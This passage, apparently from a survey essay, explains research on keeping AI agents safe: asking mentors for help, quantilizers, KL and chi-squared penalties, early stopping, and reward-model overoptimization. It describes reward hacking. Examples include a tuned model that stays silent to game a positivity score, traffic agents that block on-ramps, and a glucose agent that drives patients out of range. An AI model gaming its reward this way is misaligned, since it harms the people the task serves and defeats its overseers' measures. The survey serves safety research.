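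An agent this cautious wouldn't explore much, so it also has a mentor, which could be a person or a trusted policy. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would get. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the agent defers to the mentor, which chooses the next action. For example, if the agent's worst-case value is 0.6, the sampled mentor would get 0.9, and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers with 15% probability. If the gap shrinks to 0.02, the probability falls to 1%. The agent also defers whenever its own worst-case value is zero.

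Cohen and Hutter proved that the probability of the agent deferring to its mentor tends to zero, while the agent's policy becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's. They assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true policy. The agent defers when the mentor might do much better, and it eventually learns enough from what happens to rule this out.

Their safety result covers the agent's whole lifetime. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. If the agent's list is rich enough, it contains a model that matches the true world exactly until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation can count against this model while $E$ hasn't happened. As long as the model stays among the top ones, the worst-case value of causing $E$ is zero, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor. The chance that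 it ever causes $E$ first is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true model and $c_E$ is the initial probability of the zero-reward model relative to it. If $w(\mu)$ is 1% and $c_E$ is 0.1%, the designers need a $\beta$ of 99.99999% to keep this chance below 1%.

Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, which partly answers the worry about forgotten variables. But the agent is intractable except with very simple lists, and although its questions are guaranteed to become rarer, the guarantee doesn't include a rate. For example, if the agent deferred with probability $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, that probability would tend to zero, but the agent would still defer about 2,000 times in its first million steps and never stop completely. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but they note that it is impossible to bound the agent's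 total losses in fully general worlds because the world may contain traps.

Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 agent, which switches to a mentor when its predicted value drops too low, isn't computable either. Its safety also depends on the mentors never causing the bad event, even though each mentor takes over in a situation that other policies created. If the agent has already built a successor, a mentor who takes over the original may be unable to stop the successor.

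### Why rare questions can be fatal

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replaced the list of world models with an assumption about similarity. At each of $T$ steps, the agent observes an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving all $T$ steps is the product of these, so small risks compound. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

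The agent never observes these chances. It can learn only by asking, and by assuming that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let $\pi^m(x)$ be the mentor's action for input $x$, and let $\mu(x, y)$ be the chance that action $y$ avoids catastrophe there. Plaut and colleagues assume that for some constant $L$,

$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

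Under local generalization, if the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation $x'$, the extra risk is at most $L$ times the distance between $x'$ and the agent's current situation.

Even with this assumption, they proved that an agent that rarely asks questions can't, in general, stay safe. If the number of questions is sublinear in $T$, meaning that the fraction of steps with a question tends to zero, then the worst-case chance of catastrophe tends to 100%, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

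The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent can't use what it learns in one section to work out which action is safe in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps, 100 questions, and $L = 1$. A wrong action has at most a 0.005% chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent has no information about at least 99% of the sections, so it picks the wrong action about half the time. Its chance of surviving all million steps is about four in a million. With 20,000 sections and 10,000 questions, its chance is still only about 4%.

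The failure in this proof comes from a mentor whose behaviour is too complicated to learn from a few examples. The inputs are random, so the failure doesn't depend on an optimizer or an adversary choosing them.

This can be reconciled with the results of Cohen and Hutter, whose agent also asks less and less. They fix one world and wait as long as necessary, while Plaut and colleagues fix the number of steps and then choose the worst world for it, so the number of sections can grow with $T$. Cohen and Hutter's result about matching the mentor compares how well the agent and mentor would do from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already ruined its prospects can still satisfy it. Only their separate result about unprecedented events limits the damage along the way.

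### When the mentor's behaviour is simple enough

Plaut and colleagues also proved that if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple in one of two ways, the agent can ask at a vanishing rate and still have a chance of survival that approaches the mentor's.

Suppose a mentor approves any speed for the coffee robot up to some limit between 0 and 1 metre per second, and the robot has to learn the limit. Each possible limit gives a different rule for approving speeds. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. Here, a rule can approve or reject a speed of 0.3, depending on the limit. But no rule approves the faster of two speeds and rejects the slower, so the VC dimension is 1.

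The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing each input in response to the earlier ones. For speed limits, it is infinite, because the adversary can present 0.5, declare the learner's prediction wrong, and repeat this forever with the midpoint of whatever range is left. The class with one positive string shows how much stricter KWIK learning is, since its Littlestone dimension is only 1. The learner can predict "negative" until its single mistake.

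A finite Littlestone dimension is enough for the positive theorem, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are also smooth, which means that the adversary chooses only a probability distribution for each input, and this distribution isn't too concentrated. Formally, a distribution $D$ is $\sigma$-smooth if

$$D(X) \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\,U(X)$$

for every set of inputs $X$, where $U$ is the uniform distribution. With $\sigma = 0.01$, a set that contains one input in 10,000 can come up at most 1% of the time. This stops the adversary from repeatedly aiming at a tiny range of speeds.

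The first part of the algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, updates the weights after occasional random questions to the mentor, and usually follows a policy with a high weight. The second part asks the mentor whenever the current input is far from every earlier input where the mentor took the proposed action. The first part makes mistakes rare, and the second limits the harm from each mistake because the agent acts alone only when the mentor has taken the same action on a similar input.

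### Mistakes that can't be undone

In the 2024 model, Plaut and colleagues compare the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so an agent could do well in the comparison even after its own earlier actions had left it with only bad options. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) fixes this problem by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state, letting each follow its own path, and then comparing their total rewards.

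They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, but the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. Asking the mentor solves this at once. More generally, they prove that if an agent's total risk relative to the mentor is at most $R$ for every possible pattern of risks, then it loses at most $(T+1)R$ in reward over $T$ steps. Their algorithm makes $R$ shrink fast enough that the average loss per step tends to zero, and the rate of questions also tends to zero.

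However, both rates fall very slowly. If it takes $n$ features to describe a situation, the number of questions grows roughly like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

which Plaut and colleagues describe as "only barely sublinear" for large $n$. Ignoring the constants, this is what the formula gives after a billion steps:

| Features | Steps with a question |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 20 | 61% |
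| 100 | 90% |

The coffee robot has four features, so this bound allows it well over 100 million questions. If its reward is a weighted sum of those features and people's ratings are exact, KWIK learning needs four questions. It needs so few because each answer about a weighted sum constrains the scores of plans everywhere, whereas under local generalization an answer constrains only nearby situations, and the agent has to cover the whole space with examples.

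These numbers are upper limits, so an agent might need far fewer questions in practice. Plaut and colleagues expect that giving the agent examples at the start could help a lot. But the algorithm also has to measure the similarity between situations perfectly. That amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) considers an agent that has no mentor but can decline to act when an input seems unfamiliar. If every input is far from anything familiar, the agent has no safe way to explore, and its average loss compared with the best policy can't tend to zero. An agent whose best plans are all new would be in a similar position if nobody could answer its questions.

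### When an optimizer picks the inputs

These theorems apply to an agent that searches for plans if we treat each plan as an input that the mentor approves or rejects. The KWIK limits and the theorem for a finite Littlestone dimension still hold because both allow any sequence of inputs. Optimization pressure can make the agent ask its questions sooner, but it can't raise their number above the limit.

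The result for smooth inputs is much weaker in this setting. Suppose the agent draws $N$ ordinary plans and takes the best. Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that this makes any plan at most $N$ times as likely to be chosen as in a single draw, so the choice is smooth with $\sigma = 1/N$ relative to the ordinary plans. The 2025 limit on questions contains a term proportional to $1/\sigma$. With $N$ at one million and only one feature, the limit allows a question at every step until the agent has taken about $10^{24}$ steps. If the agent always takes the best plan from a continuous range, its choice isn't smooth for any positive $\sigma$, and the theorem doesn't apply.

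A limit this loose doesn't prove that the agent will ask often, but the speed example shows how it could. Suppose the robot has learned that 0.70 metres per second is acceptable and 0.71 isn't. If someone suggests speeds at random, only 1% of them are ambiguous. But the robot gets more reward by going faster, so the speeds most worth trying are between 0.70 and 0.71. Ten well-chosen questions would shrink this range about a thousandfold, but the speeds most worth trying would still be inside it. The ambiguous share of all speeds can get arbitrarily close to zero while every speed that could improve on the robot's current choice remains ambiguous.

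In this case the robot can settle for 0.70 and stop asking, and lose less than 0.01 metres per second. So an agent may not need to ask about its preferred plan if a familiar one is almost as good. This won't help if an unfamiliar plan seems far better than any familiar one, and very capable agents may often find such plans.

The wiki entry *Reliable prediction* mentions that a learner looking for informative questions may ask people "weird" ones, and that designers can reduce this by allowing only questions from a realistic source. This could keep the questions sensible, but an optimizer may prefer plans that such a source would almost never produce.

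Inputs that respond to the learner can prevent learning even when there is no catastrophe to avoid. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers an assistant that must infer a person's preference from their action. The person has at least three possible preferences and fewer actions than preferences, so some preferences will be hard to signal. If the environment can choose each round's preference based on earlier play, then in some games every learning algorithm keeps losing points. With two possible actions, the average loss is at least one sixth of a point per round, however long the game lasts. Asking more questions wouldn't help much if the answers couldn't distinguish the preferences that matter.

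### Doing as well as the mentor

Most of these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. If the mentor has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period, the chance for an agent that meets the guarantee will approach 90% too. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that such a guarantee is worthless if the mentor is almost certain to fail, and suggest that people should perhaps avoid an application if no safe mentor exists for it.

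This is a sensible standard for ordinary tasks. A robotic surgeon that is as safe as a good human surgeon and rarely needs supervision would be very useful. The mentor only has to act safely when asked, and doesn't have to recognize danger in someone else's plan.

The standard is less helpful for a strong agent, which people would build because it can find plans that they can't. In the Plaut models, the mentor shows what they would do, and the guarantee doesn't cover how an agent could safely do much better. If we instead ask the mentor to approve or reject the agent's own plans, the mentor does have to recognize danger. If the mentor approves a plan with a hidden flaw, the theorem still treats that approval as correct, so copying it doesn't count against the agent.

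Cohen and Hutter's agent can do better than its mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which always earns twice as much as the other. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half of the time. But they proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, provided it isn't too hard to compute which actions those are. The agent may still improve considerably on the mentor by combining and selecting from the mentor's possible actions, but it probably won't follow a plan that begins with something no mentor would do.

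### Questions per step and questions per preferred plan

"The rate of questions tends to zero" describes an average over all steps. Suppose an agent takes a million steps, of which 999,000 are routine and 1,000 carry out some new plan. If it asks at each of those 1,000 steps and no others, it asks at 0.1% of all steps even though it asks every time its judgement is untested.

An agent that rarely asks about any given candidate plan can still ask many questions per decision. If it checks a million candidates before each decision and asks about one in 10,000, it asks people 100 questions for every plan it carries out. It can avoid most of these by ranking the candidates first and asking only about the top one. If the answer is no, it has to move on to the next candidate, which may also be ambiguous, as with the 1,000 odd plans.

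The rate of questions can also approach zero while the agent still has many to ask each time it becomes more capable. For one kind of plan with an unknown limit, like the robot's speed, about seven exact answers are enough to locate the limit to within 1% of the range. Suppose the agent gains new abilities at step 10,000, step 1 million and step 100 million, which open up 10, 100 and 1,000 new kinds of plan. These gains lead to 70, 700 and 7,000 questions. As a share of all steps so far, the total falls from 0.7% to about 0.08% and then to 0.008%. But after the third gain, people have to answer 7,000 questions before the agent can use all its new abilities safely.

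In a fixed finite class, such bursts must end, because the agent asks at most $|H|-1$ questions in total. The same is true for a weighted sum with a fixed set of features and exact answers. If a gain in capability adds 50 features that no earlier plan had changed, the agent may need up to 50 further answers, which is still very few. A strong agent can therefore keep its questions rare only if its new abilities raise few questions that earlier answers don't settle. If each gain instead opens up many largely unrelated situations, the agent is closer to the worst case of Plaut and colleagues, where new sections appear faster than the agent asks about them.

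## The view that optimization itself should be limited

Designers could also keep questions rare by having the agent stay close to familiar plans, where its hypotheses seldom disagree. Taylor and colleagues call this mild optimization.

Telling an agent to stop at a plan that is good enough, the obvious way to limit optimization, still allows extreme plans because the threshold only rules out plans that do too little. Taylor and colleagues point out that if an agent needs a 99.9% chance of making at least 1,234,567 paperclips, the first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which easily meets the requirement.

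### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), limits how unusual a plan can be. Designers choose a trusted distribution over actions, for example by weighting each action according to how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. With that weighting, it imitates the person when $q$ is 1, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions a person might take.

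A quantilizer makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. The expected harm from its choice is therefore at most $1/q$ times the expected harm from an action drawn from that distribution, even for harms that nobody thought to measure. The limit $p/q$ on ambiguous plans is a special case of this bound. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on expected harm achieves a higher expected score.

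Designers can use this limit to see how much harm they risk at each level of optimization. Suppose the scores of ordinary plans are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that one ordinary plan in a thousand is ambiguous, and that each ambiguous plan does 10 units of harm that its score leaves out.

| Fraction kept ($q$) | Average score | Ambiguous share, at most | Expected hidden cost, at most | Guaranteed total |
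|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 1% | 0.1 | 1.66 |
| 2.5% | 2.34 | 4% | 0.4 | 1.94 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 10% | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 100% | 10 | −6.63 |

Moving from imitation to the top 10% adds 1.76 to the average score and at most 0.09 to the expected hidden cost. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% adds only 0.7 to the score and could add 9 to the cost. Keeping about 2.5% of plans gives the best guarantee in this example.

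Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that this kind of guarantee holds only if plans can't be much better than they look. Suppose half of the person's ordinary plans have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of 1,000. The hidden effects average to zero, but the top half of the plans by score might contain every harmful plan and none of the beneficial ones. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

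Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, though the designer wanted it to travel. Ordinary maximizers exploited the flaw in all three games and did worse than the quantilizers. But the quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only when they kept the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including video pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied. Carey notes that the quantilizers learned from a sample of demonstrations and only approximated the right distribution, so they could fall short of the guarantee.

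Quantilizers also perform poorly in repeated games, as MIRI acknowledges, and the limit weakens when an agent makes many decisions. Each decision can multiply the probability of an action by $1/q$, so after ten decisions at $q = 10\%$, a sequence of actions can be ten billion times as likely as it was for the person. If the person would take a disastrous sequence one time in a trillion, the quantilizer might take it 1% of the time. Designers can avoid this by having the agent choose a policy for the whole task at once, but they then need a trusted distribution over entire policies.

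### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models usually limit optimization in a different way. While tuning a model to score well on a learned reward, they subtract a penalty for moving away from a trusted base policy. The penalty is usually based on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the agent takes action $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and the base policy takes it with probability $b(x)$, the divergence is

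$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \sum_x \pi(x) \ln \frac{\pi(x)}{b(x)}.$$

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. An agent that always takes an action the base policy takes once in 22,000 times has a divergence of 10 nats. If the base policy would never take some action, an agent that might take it has an infinite divergence, so any finite limit rules that action out.

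A quantilizer's KL divergence from its trusted distribution is $\ln(1/q)$, or 2.3 nats for the top 10%. Other policies with the same divergence can favor rare plans much more. If one plan in a thousand is ambiguous, as in the table above, that quantilizer picks an ambiguous plan at most 1% of the time, but an agent limited to 2.3 nats can pick one 43% of the time if it otherwise behaves normally. This is because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so a few very large ratios add relatively little.

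### What an imitation can't rule out

The base policy is usually a model trained to predict what people do, so it only approximates the people designers trust. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference can make the limit ineffective.

Suppose a person never presses a certain button, but a model of that person assigns a 1% chance to pressing it. The model is a good approximation, since the person's divergence from it is only 0.01 nats. An agent that presses the button 1% of the time can match the model exactly, with a divergence of zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite because the person never presses the button.

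Such gaps are unavoidable in new situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages over every computable hypothesis about how the person it imitates behaves and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. For any event that hasn't happened yet, each ordinary hypothesis has a counterpart that makes the same predictions until the event and then predicts that the person will do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Both hypotheses fit the data because they have agreed about everything so far.

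If the second hypothesis takes $\Delta$ more bits to write down, it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. No amount of data the imitator sees before the event can lower this ratio. Once the event happens, the agent can switch to maximizing its reward with a total divergence of at most $\Delta$ bits.

The extra description can be short, because "find the plan with the highest reward" is a simple rule even when the plan is complicated. If it took 100 bits, it would add at most about 69 nats to the total divergence, however many actions the agent took. Over 100,000 actions, that averages less than 0.001 nats per action. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider the total divergence, not only the average per step.

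More training data helps very little. It can make the simplest event that hasn't happened yet harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows only that the limit may not prevent the agent from getting nearly maximal reward, which is dangerous only if the reward is flawed and the agent can find the flaw. Because nobody could run the idealized imitator, Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a real language model.

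### The silent teacher

The agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and the language model Mixtral, which was also the agent's base policy, wrote the student's. The agent's reward was another model's score of how positive each student reply sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. Cohen and colleagues gave the agent a fixed KL budget for each 256-token conversation (tokens are words or pieces of words) because they had trouble tuning the usual per-token penalty. A weak penalty stopped mattering once the agent found a good enough strategy, and a strong one kept it from learning anything.

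With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. It used much of its budget early in the conversation to establish a pattern in which neither side spoke. Continuing the pattern then used almost no more of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which let it fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it followed the same strategy less reliably.

Ten nats of divergence from the imitative model would be enough to make a behaviour certain if that model gave it a one-in-22,000 chance. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent probably diverged more from real teachers than from the model that imitates them.

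When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untuned model to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7%. Making the conversations longer without raising the budget didn't make silence less frequent. With 20 nats, silence became more frequent, even though the agent had a smaller budget per token.

The result supports the claim that an agent incurs little penalty for exploiting simple behaviour that its base policy hasn't ruled out. It doesn't test the whole theorem, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing reward, and the agent didn't have to wait for anything unprecedented to happen. Mixtral is also far weaker than current models. A better imitator might rule out the silent teacher, but the theorem suggests that other simple behaviours would remain.

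### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose a base policy that gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any plausible hypothesis, instead of the average. Suppose a teacher can explain something, tell a joke or stay silent, and two hypotheses about the teacher are plausible.

| | Explain | Joke | Stay silent | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
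| Hypothesis 2 | 60% | 20% | 20% | – |
| Average, with equal weights | 65% | 25% | 10% | – |
| Lowest probability | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

An agent limited by the average probabilities can choose silence, but one limited by the lowest probabilities can't, because one hypothesis gives zero probability to this teacher staying silent. The lowest probabilities add up to only 80%, so the imitator asks for help with the remaining 20% probability. Asking therefore depends on disagreement here too, but the hypotheses are about what a person would do rather than what people value.

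If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the lowest probability that any of them assigns to an action is at most the person's real probability of taking it. An agent that stays within a KL budget of the base policy built from these lowest probabilities therefore stays within the same budget of the person's real policy. It also never takes an action that the person would never take.

The questions also become rare. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier result that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite sum over all time. This is more informative than Cohen and Hutter's guarantee, which had no rate, but it still allows many questions. For example, an asking probability of $1/t^{0.4}$ at step $t$ satisfies this condition and leads to about 6,600 questions in the first million steps.

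Nobody knows how to build a practical version. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of plausible hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover the relevant possibilities. The guarantee also assumes realizability, though only for the person's behaviour, and doesn't cover harmful things the person might do.

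### A stricter measure of distance

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) recommends two changes to the usual KL penalty. One is to compare the states that policies reach as well as the actions they take. In the paper's simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy counted the price of insulin, so the agent gave slightly less of it each time. Each dose was close to what the trusted policy would give, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

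The other change is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, written $\chi^2$, which averages the probability ratio instead of its logarithm and subtracts 1. In the earlier example with a budget of 2.3 nats, the quantilizer has a $\chi^2$ of 9, compared with about 186 for the agent that picks ambiguous plans 43% of the time.

Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ under the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

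$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),$$

where each gain is relative to the trusted policy and in standard deviations of that reward. For a quantilizer that makes a single decision, $\chi^2$ is $1/q - 1$. If scores are normally distributed and $r$ is 0.8, keeping the top quarter of plans guarantees a true gain of about 0.29. For the top tenth, the right side is slightly negative, so the formula guarantees no gain at all. A correlation of 0.8 sounds high, but it supports very little optimization if we insist on a guarantee.

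They trained agents in four realistic settings, with these median true rewards (higher is better):

| Setting | Trusted policy | No limit | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
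| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Without a limit, every agent did much worse than the trusted policy. In traffic control, for instance, self-driving cars raised the average speed on the highway by blocking the on-ramps. The $\chi^2$ limit prevented this, and agents under it did better than the trusted policy in all four settings.

However, the table shows each method at its best strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by measuring the true reward. Designers who can't measure the true reward would have to estimate the right strength. The improvement lost to the limit also varied a lot. In glucose control, the $\chi^2$ agent achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward gave, but in the pandemic setting it achieved only 11%. The language model has no figure in the last column because its "true" reward was a larger reward model, which an agent could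 also exploit under enough pressure.

A follow-up paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, criticizes this method for optimizing a single fixed proxy and instead looks for a policy that is robust across a class of correlated proxies.

### Stopping early

Designers can also let the agent optimize freely and stop it before the true reward falls. Karwowski and colleagues used a geometric picture to work out when to stop. A policy is a point that records how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the possible policies form a shape with flat sides. A reward is a direction, and the agent moves as far as it can in the proxy's direction without leaving the shape. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rise at first. When the agent reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, and the new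 direction may lower the true reward.

If the designers know that the angle is at most $\theta$, they should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times its greatest possible rate. For an angle of up to 30 degrees, that is when the proxy rises less than half as fast as it could without any sides in the way. Every reward within 30 degrees of the proxy rises until that point, after which at least one would fall.

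This rule prevented the drop in true reward in every experiment, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Most of the possible true rewards would have kept rising if the agent had continued. If the designers underestimate the angle, the agent may do as badly as one that never stops.

The stopping point is also a natural time for a query, because it is the first point at which continuing would raise some of the possible rewards and lower others. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using it to check when the agent needs more information about the true reward. If the answer ruled out the rewards that would fall, the agent could continue. Otherwise, it would stop and keep what it had gained.

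### Whether the agent has to search for flaws

These methods all restrain an agent that would otherwise search for the highest-scoring plan. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that designers shouldn't build such an agent. Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about his mother judging that he works hard. Only the second child gains anything by fooling her. Similarly, an agent that wants high ratings for its plans has a reason to look for plans that fool the rating process, while an agent that wants diamonds has a reason to avoid those plans, because they won't produce diamonds.

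In the discussion of *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner reports usually considering at most three plans in a planning session and putting most of the work into coming up with good ones. An agent that understands the optimizer's curse would also avoid searching in ways that make it worse.

One commenter replied that people search in this limited way and still invent cults and crazy ideologies. An AI as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as a society does, and so might make such mistakes just as often. Turner accepted that some risk remains, but expected an agent that tries to avoid errors to find far fewer than one that benefits from them. Turner also conceded that a child with bad values would still be dangerous.

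This matters because training is also a search. Suppose developers train thousands of versions of an agent and keep the one whose results people rate highest. If the raters can't tell staged smiles from real ones, the version they keep may simply value smiles. It might consider only three plans and never try to fool anyone, but all three would be efficient ways to produce smiles, because training had already selected for that goal before the agent made any plans.

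Turner's argument is convincing about errors that the agent itself would recognize as errors. In Yudkowsky's terms, the agent has a reason to avoid plans that exploit the gap between its estimate $U$ and its target $T$. It has no such reason to avoid plans that exploit a gap between $T$ and people's values $V$, because those plans give it exactly what it wants. Still, training can select only for flaws that affect the results people rate, while an agent that searches for high ratings can keep finding new flaws after training ends. Removing the agent's search should therefore reduce the problem, even though training can still select for flaws.

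### Tasks that need unusual plans

Limited optimization works worst when ordinary plans rarely succeed. Suppose that in the trusted distribution, a fraction $s$ of plans would complete the task and a fraction $p$ are ambiguous. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of plans. To succeed reliably, it needs a $q$ no larger than about $s$, so the upper bound on its chance of picking an ambiguous plan, $p/q$, is at least about $p/s$. This bound is useful only if success is much more common than ambiguity among ordinary plans.

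If 5% of a person's drafts of a letter are good enough and one in 10,000 is ambiguous, the limit is 0.2%. But if only one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, the limit stays below 1% only if fewer than one plan in 100 billion is ambiguous. A KL budget has the same problem. Making a one-in-a-billion plan certain takes 20.7 nats, slightly more than the budget that let the silent teacher take over the conversation.

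The agent could instead reach an unusual plan through many ordinary steps, as people do, but its departures from trusted behaviour can accumulate. Designers could also start from a more capable trusted policy, for which good plans are less unusual. They would have to show that its ordinary plans are safe, which is harder when people can't judge those plans well.

Cohen and colleagues expect their method to allow moderately superhuman performance and acknowledge that it could limit an agent's full potential. That may be enough for many tasks, but it may not satisfy developers whose competitors accept no such limit. One of Turner's critics predicted that an AI that limits its search would lose to one with equal resources that searches as hard as it can. Turner answered that searching every plan wastes effort, because the agent must also defend its own judgement against the worst plans it finds.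 This is a good reason not to search everything, but it doesn't show that an agent confined to familiar plans would keep up.

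## Does disagreement rise under optimization, and does it reveal error?

Querying and pessimism both use disagreement between hypotheses as a warning. The warning works only if the hypotheses disagree more about the plans that optimization selects, and also get those plans wrong. Researchers can test both conditions on reward models for language, because they can train several on the same preferences and compare their scores. Such a group is called an ensemble, and each member is roughly one hypothesis that fits the data.

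### How much optimization a learned reward can take

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as optimization pressure on a proxy increases. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label which answer was better in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then either tuned a language model to score well on a proxy or used it to generate up to 60,000 answers to a prompt and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

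They measured the pressure by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For picking the best of $n$ answers, the gain in gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is how quickly that rate falls. For example, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and return to zero with about 200 billion. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets, so the decline is slower. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

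Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters didn't overoptimize more than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This is some evidence that a more capable optimizer doesn't necessarily do more damage under the same pressure. But Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the pattern may not hold for models that can.

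The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the formula fit with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length bias, a well-known flaw in learned rewards, didn't remove the overoptimization.

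Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of data can support. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they found that the achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}.$$

In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed values. The learner has no data on answers that appear in no comparison, so it can only expect them to be average. $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $2M$ normal values exceeds the average by about $\sqrt{2\ln(2M)}$ standard deviations, which limits how far above average the learner's chosen answer can be expected to be. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million nearly doubles the logarithm but raises this limit by only about 38%.

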